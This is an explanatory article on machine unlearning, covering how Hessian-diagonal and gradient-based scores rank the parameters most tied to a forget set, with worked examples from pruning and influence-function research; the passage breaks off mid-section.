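# Using the Hessian diagonal to find the parameters most sensitive to particular training data

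## Loss curvature and the search for the parameters behind particular data

The Hessian diagonal of a neural network contains one number for each parameter, which measures how sharply the network's error curves when only that parameter changes. Engineers first used it in 1989 to decide which parts of a network they could delete. Researchers in machine unlearning try to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. They now use the Hessian diagonal, or substitutes that are easier to compute, to look for the parts of the model that depend most on those data.

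### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network uses a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Its parameters are the numbers in these steps that training can adjust. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next.

The loss measures how badly a model's outputs match the right answers. For image classifiers, it is commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss on a picture is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training loss is the average over all the training pictures.

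The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. A positive slope means that raising the parameter slightly would raise the loss. Training starts from random parameter values. At each step, the training program picks a small batch of examples, computes the gradient on that batch, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its slope. It repeats this many thousands of times.

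Each training step therefore changes nearly all the parameters at once, by amounts averaged over every example in the batch, and the next step starts from the result. The finished model file holds only the final values, with no record of which pictures moved a given weight from 0.12 to 0.15. Anyone who wants to trace a piece of data to particular parameters therefore has to infer the connection from other evidence.

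### Sharp valleys and flat ones

When training has gone well, the parameters are near a minimum of the training loss. The gradient is then close to zero for every parameter, so it is little help in finding which ones matter. The second derivative, the rate at which the gradient changes, still differs from one parameter to the next.

If a network has one parameter, w, and its loss is 100(w − 3)², the loss is lowest at w = 3, where its slope is zero and its second derivative is 200. If the loss is (w − 3)² instead, the minimum is still at w = 3, but the second derivative is 2. Moving w from 3 to 3.1 raises the first loss by 1.0 and the second by 0.01. Near the minimum, the rise is half the second derivative times the square of the step, so a hundred times the curvature means a hundred times the increase in loss for the same step. The exact value of w therefore matters much more for the first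 loss than for the second, where almost any nearby value would do.

A real network has a second derivative for every pair of parameters, and the Hessian is the table of all of them. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. The Hessian diagonal contains the entries where i and j are the same, so it has one number per parameter, with the same meaning as in the one-parameter example. The other entries describe interactions, meaning how much moving one parameter changes the effect on the loss of moving another.

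Most of the Hessian's entries lie off the diagonal and describe interactions between parameters. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) called the Hessian "enormous" at 6.5 million entries, for a network with only about 2,600 parameters. ResNet-18, an image classifier used in many unlearning experiments, has 11,689,512 parameters in its standard thousand-category version, according to PyTorch's *resnet18* page, and 11,181,642 with ten categories. The Hessian of the ten-category version has about 125 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take some 500 terabytes, or half that if the matrix's symmetry is used. The diagonal takes about 45 megabytes, the same as the network.

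Computing the full Hessian is even less feasible for language models. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) computes the exact matrix for only a small subset of a model's parameters because of memory and hardware limits.

The Hessian diagonal takes little memory to store, but *HesScale* (2022), a paper on approximating it, notes that the work of computing it exactly typically grows with the square of the number of parameters. In practice, people estimate it or replace it with something easier to compute.

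### What unlearning aims at

The forget set is the part of the training data whose effect a developer wants to locate or remove, and the retain set is the rest. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. The reference for judging the result is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) gives the strict version as an equation. Let A be the training procedure, D the whole dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

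U(D, F, A(D)) = A(D ∖ F),

where D ∖ F is the dataset without the forget set. Training involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the batches, so two retrained models rarely agree number for number. The equation makes sense for a fixed random seed, or as a claim about the whole spread of models that training can produce.

The goal of forgetting is a model that behaves like one retrained without the forget set, the data to be removed. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained small image classifiers and then tried to remove the influence of a hundred images of a single class. The original models made no errors on those images. Models retrained without them got 15.3% wrong on a dataset of celebrity faces and 19.3% wrong on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The retrained models had learned most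 of what they needed from the other images of the class, so a model that got all hundred images wrong would have been further from the goal than one that got most of them right. The retrained models' error reached 100% only when the forget set was the entire class.

### Why anyone wants to find the parameters

Personal data is the reason papers give most often. Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, cite an earlier finding that Google's text prediction tool might fill in credit card numbers from its training data. European data protection law lets people demand the deletion of their data, and Malekmohammadi and colleagues interpret this right as covering models trained on that data. According to *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, from Privacy Laws & Business, the UK's data protection regulator acknowledged in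 October 2026 that current ways of training large general-purpose models "present technical challenges" under the law and said it was raising the problem with the government.

A second reason for unlearning is bad data. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit", to the training set of a road-sign classifier. The model may then work normally until someone puts such a sticker on a real sign. Honest labelling mistakes have similar but less dramatic effects. If the developer discovers the bad examples after training, those examples are the forget set, and the remaining problem is how to undo their effect on the model.

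The forget set is harder to define for hazardous knowledge. A language model might have learned from scientific papers how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and its developer would like to remove that knowledge but keep the rest of what the model knows about biology. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), the targets of the early unlearning benchmarks for language models included hazardous information and the text of the Harry Potter books.

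Retraining would settle the first two cases, but Boglioni and colleagues judge it infeasible for today's language models, and it requires that the developer still have the data. The alternative is to edit the model in place, which makes it important to locate the right parameters. Changing fewer of them should take less computation and do less harm to the model's other abilities. Edits in the wrong place may also leave the information in the model. Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model to raise its loss on the forget set. When the forget set was a whole class, the model's error on that class rose to 100%, as in the retrained model. But when they trained it on the same images again, it recovered very quickly, which suggests that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

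### The hypothesis

Searching for the parameters behind particular data assumes that such parameters exist. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) state this assumption explicitly, saying that some parameters are probably important for the forget set but unimportant for the retain set. In their example of a face, some parameters detect that a picture contains a person and are also used for thousands of other pictures. Others may mainly detect that the person is Jane Smith, and these are the ones to change if she asks for deletion.

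The hypothesis under test also holds that curvature reveals which parameters these are. Malekmohammadi and colleagues claim that the parameters with the largest Hessian diagonal entries contribute most to unlearning. But a network might well have Jane Smith parameters that the Hessian diagonal fails to pick out, because curvature measures how much the loss would increase if a parameter moved now, not how far her photographs moved it during training. Or the effect of her photographs might be spread across so many parameters that no short list accounts for it.

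Some evidence supports the first part. Golatkar and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from the same random seed, one with the digit 5 in its training data and one without, and compared their filters, the small groups of weights that respond to particular shapes. Some filters had specialised in 5s and differed between the two networks, while others were identical. This is an illustration from one small network with an entire class removed, so it is weak evidence about the effect of removing a hundred photographs or a single phone number.

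### From pruning to unlearning

Researchers first used curvature to rank parameters for pruning, which means deleting parameters to make a network smaller. Le Cun and colleagues pruned a network that read handwritten zip code digits. They used the Hessian diagonal and the size of each parameter to estimate how much damage deleting it would do, then deleted the parameters with the lowest estimates. This worked far better than deleting parameters at random. After further training, the network performed almost as well without 1,500 of its parameters, about 60% of the total.

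A quarter of a century later, the same reasoning was applied to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Ordinary training on a new task tends to badly degrade performance on the old one. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) addressed this by penalising changes to each parameter's old value, with a stronger penalty where the old task was more sensitive. They measured sensitivity with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a substitute for the second derivative that needs only gradients. Penalties weighted this way let the network learn the new task while retaining the old one, whereas with equal penalties on all parameters it kept much of the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

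Unlearning instead aims to disturb the parameters that one part of the data depends on. Golatkar and colleagues added random noise to the weights, with the most noise where the loss on the retain set was flattest, and described part of their method as a form of "optimal brain damage". In the test with a hundred celebrity photographs, the method raised error on new faces from 10.2% to 14.5%, compared with 10.3% after retraining. Foster and colleagues replaced the noise with selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks only the parameters that score disproportionately high on the forget set. *PrivacyCD* (2025) applies similar scores to another kind of model, software that estimates what a student has mastered. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still includes both selective synaptic dampening and a diagonal-curvature correction among its comparison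 methods.

In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues could check their ranking directly by deleting the weights and measuring the loss, because the loss after deletion was exactly what they cared about. Unlearning has no such simple check, because nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that using one localisation method to grade another shows only whether the two agree. A successful edit is also weak evidence that the right parameters were found, because the objective that drives the edit may explain the success. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, therefore ask whether a random choice of equally many parameters would have worked just as well.

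## Turning a second derivative into a score for one parameter

Curvature alone is not enough to rank the parameters, because the rise in loss also depends on how far each one moves. Every curvature score therefore relies on an assumption about that distance, and often on another about the slope at the starting point.

### The loss after a small step

Take one parameter with value θ. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to it, and h its entry in the Hessian diagonal. Moving the parameter by a distance d changes the loss by approximately

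gd + ½hd².

The first term is the slope times the distance, but the slope changes from g at the start of the step to about g + hd at the end. Its average is g + ½hd, and multiplying that by d gives both terms. This is the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss. It is exact when the loss is a parabola. Otherwise it leaves out terms in d³ and higher powers, which are negligible for small steps but can be large for big ones.

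If two parameters change together, their separate effects on the loss add up, along with an interaction term, h₁₂d₁d₂. A score for one parameter has to leave out such terms because they depend on how the other parameters change.

### The score in Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues called the rise in loss from deleting a parameter its saliency. The direct way to find it is to set each parameter to zero in turn and measure the loss again, but they considered this far too laborious. Under three assumptions, the Taylor expansion estimates the saliency of every parameter from a single set of derivatives.

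They assumed that training had converged, so that the network was at a local minimum, g was zero and the term gd disappeared. They assumed that the loss was nearly quadratic, so that they could ignore the higher powers of d. And they assumed that deleting several parameters does as much damage as the separate deletions added together, which removes the interaction terms. Deletion moves a parameter from θ to zero, so d = −θ, and what remains is

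½hθ².

At a local minimum h cannot be negative, so by this estimate a deletion can only raise the loss or leave it unchanged.

The score includes the factor θ² because deleting a parameter sets it to zero, which changes it by |θ|. A parameter with high curvature may already be so close to zero that removing it hardly matters. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) includes the same factor for the same reason in a score built from squared gradients. *WoodFisher* (2020) points out that if every parameter had the same curvature, the ranking would depend on θ² alone, which is equivalent to magnitude pruning, where the smallest weights are deleted first.

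Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on their digit-reading network, which they had trained on about 9,300 examples. Deleting parameters in order of ½hθ² raised the training error much less than deleting the smallest parameters first. The summed scores of the deleted parameters agreed well with the measured rise in error for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the network. After that, the error rose more than the scores predicted. They attributed the gap to the interaction terms, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher powers of d, which matter more once the deletions reach larger weights.

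This is good evidence for the formula in the setting where it was tested, a small trained network with the loss measured on all the training data. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) reported that the method still often removes the wrong weights, and used the whole Hessian instead of only its diagonal.

The score also predicts only the loss, which can change differently from the measure a developer cares about, such as the number of classification errors. In an earlier version of the digit network, with 10,000 parameters, the scores showed that several large groups of parameters were expendable. Le Cun and colleagues removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

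### When training stops short of the minimum

Modern networks are rarely at an exact minimum. Developers often stop training early, when performance on held-out data stops improving, as Foster and colleagues did with the models they used to test selective synaptic dampening. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a paper on pruning language models, starts by assuming the gradient is zero, but warns that this assumption may fail in practice and adds corrections.

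The obvious repair is to keep the slope. With d = −θ, the estimated change in loss from deleting a parameter becomes

−gθ + ½hθ².

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, measured how much this helps. They pruned three image classifiers in 140 small rounds, recomputing the scores each time but never retraining between rounds. After the first round the network is no longer at a minimum, so the experiment deliberately violates Optimal Brain Damage's assumption that it is. For h they used the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. The table gives the change in training loss after the last round, averaged over five runs, with each method at its best setting. Lower is better.

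| Score | Small digit classifier | VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, θ² | 2.02 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Optimal Brain Damage, ½hθ² | 1.83 | 0.89 | 1.95 |
| Gradient only, size of gθ | 1.17 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Gradient and curvature, size of −gθ + ½hθ² | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

Keeping the gradient helped on two of the three networks and made almost no difference on VGG11. The third row weakens the case for using second derivatives, because the gradient alone did nearly as well as the gradient and curvature together.

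The number of rounds also mattered a great deal. When Laurent and colleagues used Optimal Brain Damage to do all the deletion in one round, without a penalty on large steps, the loss blew up in all five runs. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss near the current parameters, and deleting most of a network in one step moves far away from them.

After further training, the pruned networks had similar validation errors whichever of the four scores was used, with differences of no more than about half a percentage point on each network. How well a method had preserved the loss was only weakly related to how well the CIFAR-10 networks performed after this training. Many unlearning methods also train the model after choosing which parameters to change, so a better estimate of the immediate change in loss may not lead to a better final model either.

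*WoodFisher* includes a more extreme test on a digit classifier trained for only two passes over its data. Pruning with a gradient term produced a network about 5% more accurate than the unpruned one, even with up to roughly 90% of its weights removed. But the method also shifts the remaining weights to lower the loss, so some of the gain probably comes from what amounts to extra training rather than from a better choice of weights to delete.

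### The loss on the forget set

Unlearning gives a stronger reason to keep the gradient, which applies even when training has converged perfectly. To find the parameters most sensitive to the forget set, the data to be unlearned, we naturally measure the loss on that set. But the model is at a minimum of the loss on the whole training set, so the gradient of the loss on the forget set alone need not be zero.

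Write g(F) for the gradient of the loss summed over the forget set and g(R) for the same sum over the retain set. At a minimum of the total loss the two add up to zero, so

g(F) = −g(R).

*Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) builds its unlearning method on this identity. The two gradients are equal and opposite, but neither has to be zero. If the forget set has 100 examples out of 50,000, the average gradient over the forgotten examples is 499 times as large as the average over the retained ones.

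A score that assumes the forget-set gradient is zero can miss nearly all of a parameter's effect on the forget-set loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, with a retain-set loss of 9(w − 3)² and a forget-set loss of (w − 4)². Training on both sets gives w = 3.1, where the retain-set gradient is 1.8 and the forget-set gradient is −1.8. Retraining without the forget set gives w = 3, which raises the forget-set loss from 0.81 to 1.00. The first-order term accounts for 0.18 of this 0.19 increase, and the curvature term accounts for the other 0.01.

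At a minimum of the total loss, the gradient is zero and h is nonnegative for the whole training set, but neither has to be true for the forget set alone. Its h can be negative if the retain set's contribution is large enough to keep the total nonnegative.

The same reasoning applies whenever the scoring data differ from the training data. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) scored the weights of language models on ten short passages from a public collection of books, and kept the gradient because a converged model need not be at a minimum of the loss on text from another source. Removing 20% of LLaMA-7B's parameters using such weight-by-weight scores raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.6 to between 19 and 20 on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Removing parameters at random raised it to 27.5, and choosing them by the size of the weights raised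 it to 582.

Models that fit every training example perfectly are an exception. Each example's loss is then at its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every example and for any forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that a broad family of unlearning methods based on loss gradients then does nothing except add random noise. If the loss is the squared error, the curvature remains, so ½hd² is the leading term again. But the logarithmic loss common for classifiers reaches zero only if the probability of the correct label is exactly 1, so a classifier can label every training picture correctly and still have gradients on all of them. In the *WoodFisher* experiments, the gradients on individual examples did not vanish even in well-trained networks.

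Foster and colleagues justify their score by assuming that the model minimises the loss over the full dataset, so that the gradient is zero and the second derivative measures sensitivity. But they compute the score on the forget set, where the gradient need not be zero. Because the score has no first-order term, it is an incomplete estimate of the change in forget-set loss.

The score makes more sense as an estimate of the change in the model's outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Before anyone edits the model, the divergence between its current and original outputs is zero. This is the minimum, so the slope is zero too. *CoCurve* (2026), a pruning method for language models, uses this to show that the expansion of the divergence starts with the curvature term, and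 the argument works for any data, including a forget set. The second derivative here is the Fisher information, which is what Foster and colleagues compute. Laurent and colleagues similarly note that Optimal Brain Damage minimises this divergence, not the change in loss, when it uses the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian and omits the gradient.

A curvature-only score on the forget set estimates how much the predictions would change, but not in which direction. For example, a step that makes the model more certain that a photograph shows Jane Smith can score as high as one that makes it less certain.

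Other unlearning methods rely mainly on the gradient. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores each parameter by the size of gθ on the forget set, then ranks whole neurons by the average of the highest scores among their parameters. *WAGLE* (2024), a method for language models, starts with gθ for the forget loss and subtracts a second term, which is the product of the forget-loss and retain-loss gradients divided by a constant that stands in for the retain loss's Hessian diagonal. All parameters share that constant, so it doesn't show which of them have high curvature. In the experiments it ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ depending on the task. At the upper end the second term nearly disappears, leaving gθ.

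### Three scores on the same parameters

The choice of score can change the ranking completely. In the invented example below, g and h come from the loss on the forget set, and the last column estimates how much deleting the parameter would raise that loss.

| Parameter | θ | g | Curvature, h | Pruning score, ½hθ² | With gradient, −gθ + ½hθ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | **50** | 0.25 | 0.23 |
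| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2 | **1.00** | 0.10 |
| C | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | **1.60** |

A ranks first by a wide margin on raw curvature, but it is small, so deleting it moves it only 0.1. B ranks first on the pruning score because it combines moderate curvature with a longer step. Once the gradient is included, B drops to last because shrinking it lowers the forget-set loss at first, which cancels most of the rise due to curvature. C has the least curvature, but deleting it would raise the forget-set loss most because of its gradient.

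The change in loss also depends on which way the parameter moves. Moving B from 1 to 2 would raise the forget-set loss by 1.9, while moving it from 1 to 0 would raise it by 0.1. Without the gradient, the estimate is 1.0 for both moves. The gradients of the two sets are opposite at the full minimum, so to first order, any step that raises the forget-set loss lowers the retain-set loss by the same amount. Curvature alone cannot show which direction does this.

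The relative size of the gradient and curvature terms depends on the length of the step. They are equal when d is 2g/h, ignoring signs, and the gradient term is larger for any step shorter than that. For A that distance is 0.008, so the curvature term is larger for all but tiny changes. For B it is 0.9, so an unlearning method that changes B by 0.01 changes the forget-set loss by about 0.009 through the gradient and only about 0.0001 through the curvature.

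### Curvature depends on the scale of the weights

Raw curvature has a further weakness that would remain even if every gradient were zero. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing all of its outgoing weights by c cancels the change, so the network gives the same output for every input.

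The rescaling does change the curvatures. Moving the incoming weight by d now has the effect that moving it by d/c had before. The curvature term depends on the square of the step, so h for that weight is divided by c². Moving the outgoing weight by d now has the effect that moving it by cd had before, so its h is multiplied by c².

Suppose a unit has one incoming weight of 0.5 with curvature 16, and one outgoing weight of 2 with curvature 1. The incoming weight ranks far above the outgoing one by raw curvature. Multiplying the incoming weight by c = 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes the weights to 5 and 0.2, and their curvatures to 0.16 and 100. This reverses the ranking, although the network computes the same function and learned it from the same data. The product hθ² is 4 for both weights, before and after rescaling. The two weights should score equally for pruning, because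 deleting either one removes the unit's contribution and does the same damage. Rescaling also leaves the product gθ unchanged, so the full estimate for a deletion stays the same.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* against the idea that networks at flat minima perform better on new data. They proved that a ReLU network at any minimum where the Hessian is not entirely zero can be rescaled into an equivalent network with arbitrarily large curvature. In a deeper network, each layer can have its own scaling factor, as long as the factors multiply to 1.

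Normalisation makes the scale even more arbitrary. Weight normalisation splits a unit's incoming weights into a direction and a length, so multiplying the numbers that store the direction by c doesn't change the network's output and needs no compensation in the next layer. Dinh and colleagues work through this case and say the intuition is similar for batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's signals during training. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation throughout.

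Sorting all of a network's parameters by raw h is therefore risky. The top of the list may fill up with parameters from layers that happen to have small weights, even if those layers have little to do with the forget set. Rescaling individual units can also change how the weights within a layer rank. This objection applies to the claim by Malekmohammadi and colleagues that the largest Hessian diagonal entries mark the parameters that matter most for unlearning. The theorem shows that scale can distort such a ranking, but not how badly it does so in networks trained in practice. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages very uneven scales between ordinary layers.

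Dividing a parameter's curvature on the forget set by its curvature on the whole training set avoids the problem because c cancels. The selection rule in selective synaptic dampening compares these two quantities. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) adds up the Hessian diagonal within each layer and multiplies the layers' totals, which also cancels the factors. But this gives one number for the whole network, so it cannot rank individual parameters.

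The simplest remedy is to multiply the second derivative h by θ², which compares parameters after equal percentage changes instead of equal distances. The drawback for unlearning is that a weight near zero gets a score near zero, whatever its curvature. If retraining without the forget set would move a weight from 0.001 to 0.2, hθ² would almost certainly be too small to identify that weight.

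## Whether large or small curvature marks the parameters to change

A parameter can be sensitive to the forget set in two ways. First, moving the parameter can change the loss on the forget set. For steps of equal length, and leaving the gradient aside, this change grows with the parameter's curvature on the forget set, so large second derivatives mark the most sensitive parameters. Second, the parameter would move if the developer retrained the model without the forget set. This parameter shift tends to be larger where the curvature of the training loss is smaller, so a developer interested in the shift should look for small second derivatives.

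Suppose the developer wants to remove the influence of Jane Smith's photographs from a face classifier. One weight may matter a great deal for recognising her but hardly change when the model is retrained without her photographs, because changing it would worsen predictions for thousands of others. Another weight may have only a slight effect on predictions for her but change a lot, because predictions for the other photographs don't depend on it.

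### How far a parameter would move

At the minimum of the full training loss, the retain-set gradient for a parameter is −g(F). Without the forget set nothing balances that slope, and the parameter moves until the retain-set slope is zero. Let h(R) be the parameter's curvature on the retain set. Moving by d changes the slope by h(R)d, so the parameter stops when −g(F) + h(R)d = 0, or

d = g(F) / h(R).

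In the earlier example, where training on both sets gave w = 3.1, the forget-set gradient is −1.8 and the retain-set curvature is 18. The formula gives d = −0.1, which is exactly the change from 3.1 to 3.

With many parameters, g(F) becomes a list of slopes, and dividing by the curvature h(R) becomes multiplying by the inverse of the retain-set Hessian. This is one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum.

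Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, lead to nearly the same formula. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. They asked how fast the minimum starts to move when one training example counts slightly less in the loss, then extrapolated to removing the example entirely. For a whole forget set, this gives

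d ≈ H⁻¹ g(F),

where H is the Hessian of the loss summed over all the training data. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. If an example's gradient points in a direction that matters little to the others, removing the example moves the parameters further, because the move costs the others little.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests its formula for predicting how removing a training example changes the test loss. The test uses logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, trained to read handwritten digits. For each of the 500 training examples with the largest predicted influence on one test image, the paper retrains the model without that example. The predicted changes in the image's loss closely match the real ones.

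The full-data Hessian includes curvature from the forget set, which disappears when the model is retrained without that set. The Newton step uses the retain set's Hessian instead and is exact when the loss is quadratic, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. Influence functions, which use the full-data Hessian, often underestimate the effect of a removal. For logistic regression with random features and a very large training set, they proved that the Newton step is much more accurate than influence functions when the model has many more parameters than there are examples to remove. Its advantage then grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to removed examples. However, the Newton step requires more computation because each new forget set needs a new inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions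 can reuse one.

Experiments on real data show the same error. In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on images, emails and sounds, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Influence functions typically underestimated the resulting changes, while the Newton step estimated them closely. Influence functions also underestimated the effect of removing a car deliberately mislabelled as a truck, the kind of bad example an unlearning method might have to find.

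*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the formula assumes a strictly convex loss and a Hessian with positive curvature in every direction. A deep network's Hessian often has directions with almost no curvature, where the inverse becomes enormous or doesn't exist. The formula also may not approximate retraining. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) cites a finding that the formula aligns better with the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions on the remaining data consistent than with retraining.

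If we ignore interactions between parameters, the estimated shift of each one is its forget-set gradient divided by its curvature. For a given gradient, halving the curvature doubles the shift. But a parameter whose forget-set gradient is zero doesn't move, however flat the loss is.

In practice, parameters with small curvature tend to have small gradients too. If the typical gradient is proportional to the square root of the curvature, as it can be for the logarithmic loss, a parameter with a hundredth of the curvature has a tenth of the gradient. It still shifts ten times as far. This is probably the best general argument for looking at parameters with small curvature, but it applies to a forget set picked at random and may fail for one whose examples have something unusual in common.

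The gradient can also outweigh the curvature. In *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, Pan, Ying and colleagues use the length of H⁻¹g to score how hard each training example is to remove. On CIFAR-10, examples more closely tied to the sharpest directions of the loss had higher scores, probably because they also have large gradients. The scores rank examples rather than parameters, so they don't establish which parameters to change.

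### Three parameters in different orders

A hypothetical model with three independent parameters shows how much the possible rankings can differ. For each parameter w, the retain-set loss is ½rw², with curvature r and its minimum at 0, and the forget-set loss is ½f(w − 1)², with curvature f and its minimum at 1. Training on both sets puts the parameter at f/(f + r), where the two slopes cancel. Retraining without the forget set puts it at 0, so it moves a distance of f/(f + r).

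| Parameter | Retain curvature, r | Forget curvature, f | Full curvature, f + r | Size of forget gradient | Shift, f/(f + r) | Ratio, f/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| b | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.009 | 0.909 | 10 |

The three scores that a developer might use give these orders:

- Largest forget-set curvature: b, a, c.
- Largest shift: c, b, a.
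- Smallest full-data curvature: c, a, b.

Ranking the parameters by forget-set curvature puts c last, although c moves furthest. Ranking by smallest full-data curvature correctly puts c first, but then puts a ahead of b, although b moves more than four times as far. Ranking by largest full-data curvature, the rule in the abstract by Malekmohammadi and colleagues, would give the order b, a, c.

The influence-function estimate is even worse. Dividing the forget gradients by the full curvatures gives shifts of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.083, so the order is a, b, c, the reverse of the true one. The error is this large only because most of the curvature of b and c comes from the forget set and disappears when that set is removed. Dividing by the retain curvatures instead gives the exact shifts. If the forget set contributed 1% of the curvature of each parameter, the two estimates would differ by only 1%.

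The parameter that moves furthest isn't necessarily the most useful one to change. Moving b from 0.9 to 0 raises the forget-set loss by about 4.46, while moving a to its retrained value raises it by 0.18 and moving c by 0.05. Changing only b therefore produces about 95% of the rise that retraining does, and changing only c produces about 1%. For matching the retrained model's behaviour, forget-set curvature gives the best order of the three here. But if the aim is to match the retrained model's parameters, leaving c at 0.909 is the biggest error.

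The ratio of forget to retain curvature puts the parameters in the same order as the shift does, c, b, a, because the shift is q/(1 + q), where q is the ratio, and this always increases with q. A parameter moves far if its forget curvature is much larger than its retain curvature, even if both are small. Selective synaptic dampening compares curvatures in a similar way.

The agreement depends partly on the forget-set and retain-set minima being exactly 1 apart for every parameter in the example. In general, the shift is that distance multiplied by f/(f + r). If the minima for c were only 0.1 apart, c would move 0.091 and drop to last place. Its ratio would still be the highest, because curvature measures how narrow the loss is around each minimum, not how far apart the minima are.

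Rescaling a ReLU unit can also make the two rankings differ. If a were an incoming weight and the rescaling multiplied it by ten, its shift would grow from 0.2 to 2 and it would rank first by shift. Its ratio and the network's predictions would stay the same.

Parameters in a network also interact, and their curvatures change as the parameters change. The forget-set curvature can be negative, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. Retraining may end at a different minimum, especially from a different random seed, so the distance between a weight's old and new values may depend little on the forget set.

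### Unlearning in one step

The shift formula can serve directly as an unlearning method. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, wanted to correct training data as well as delete them, for example by replacing a leaked phone number or a wrong label. They start from the difference between two gradients, one on the corrected examples and one on the originals, and propose two updates:

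- First-order: d = −τ [g(corrected) − g(original)]
- Second-order: d = −H⁻¹ [g(corrected) − g(original)]

The constant τ sets the size of the first-order step, and the developer has to tune it by measuring how well the unlearning worked. The second-order update doesn't need this constant because the inverse Hessian sets the size of each step. When the developer deletes the examples without replacing them, the second-order update reduces to H⁻¹g(F), the influence-function estimate.

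Second-order updates move flat parameters much further, relative to other parameters, than first-order updates do. In the three-parameter example, a first-order step moves b about a hundred times as far as c, because b's gradient is about a hundred times as large. A second-order step moves them by similar amounts, because it divides each gradient by the parameter's curvature, and c's curvature is much lower.

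Warnecke and colleagues proved guarantees for their updates on models with strongly convex losses. When they removed features from logistic regressions, the second-order update came much closer to retraining than the other methods. On a classifier for malicious Android apps, the second-order update took 0.63 seconds, compared with 6.82 seconds for retraining and 0.02 seconds for the first-order update.

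The second derivative helped less in neural networks. Warnecke and colleagues planted a phone number in the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a small language model on the text. The first-order and second-order updates both made the number practically impossible to extract. They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels swapped, and updated only its fully connected layers, which are mainly responsible for the final prediction. With 2,500 wrong labels, both updates and ordinary fine-tuning came close to the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels. With 10,000, none of the three repaired the damage adequately. Warnecke and colleagues recommended the first-order update and fine-tuning for this task, partly because they were faster.

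### The largest entries or the smallest

Malekmohammadi and colleagues based their parameter selection on these updates. They wanted to avoid changing the whole network and to improve on the common choice of changing only the last layer. Their paper is contradictory about whether to select large or small entries of the Hessian diagonal.

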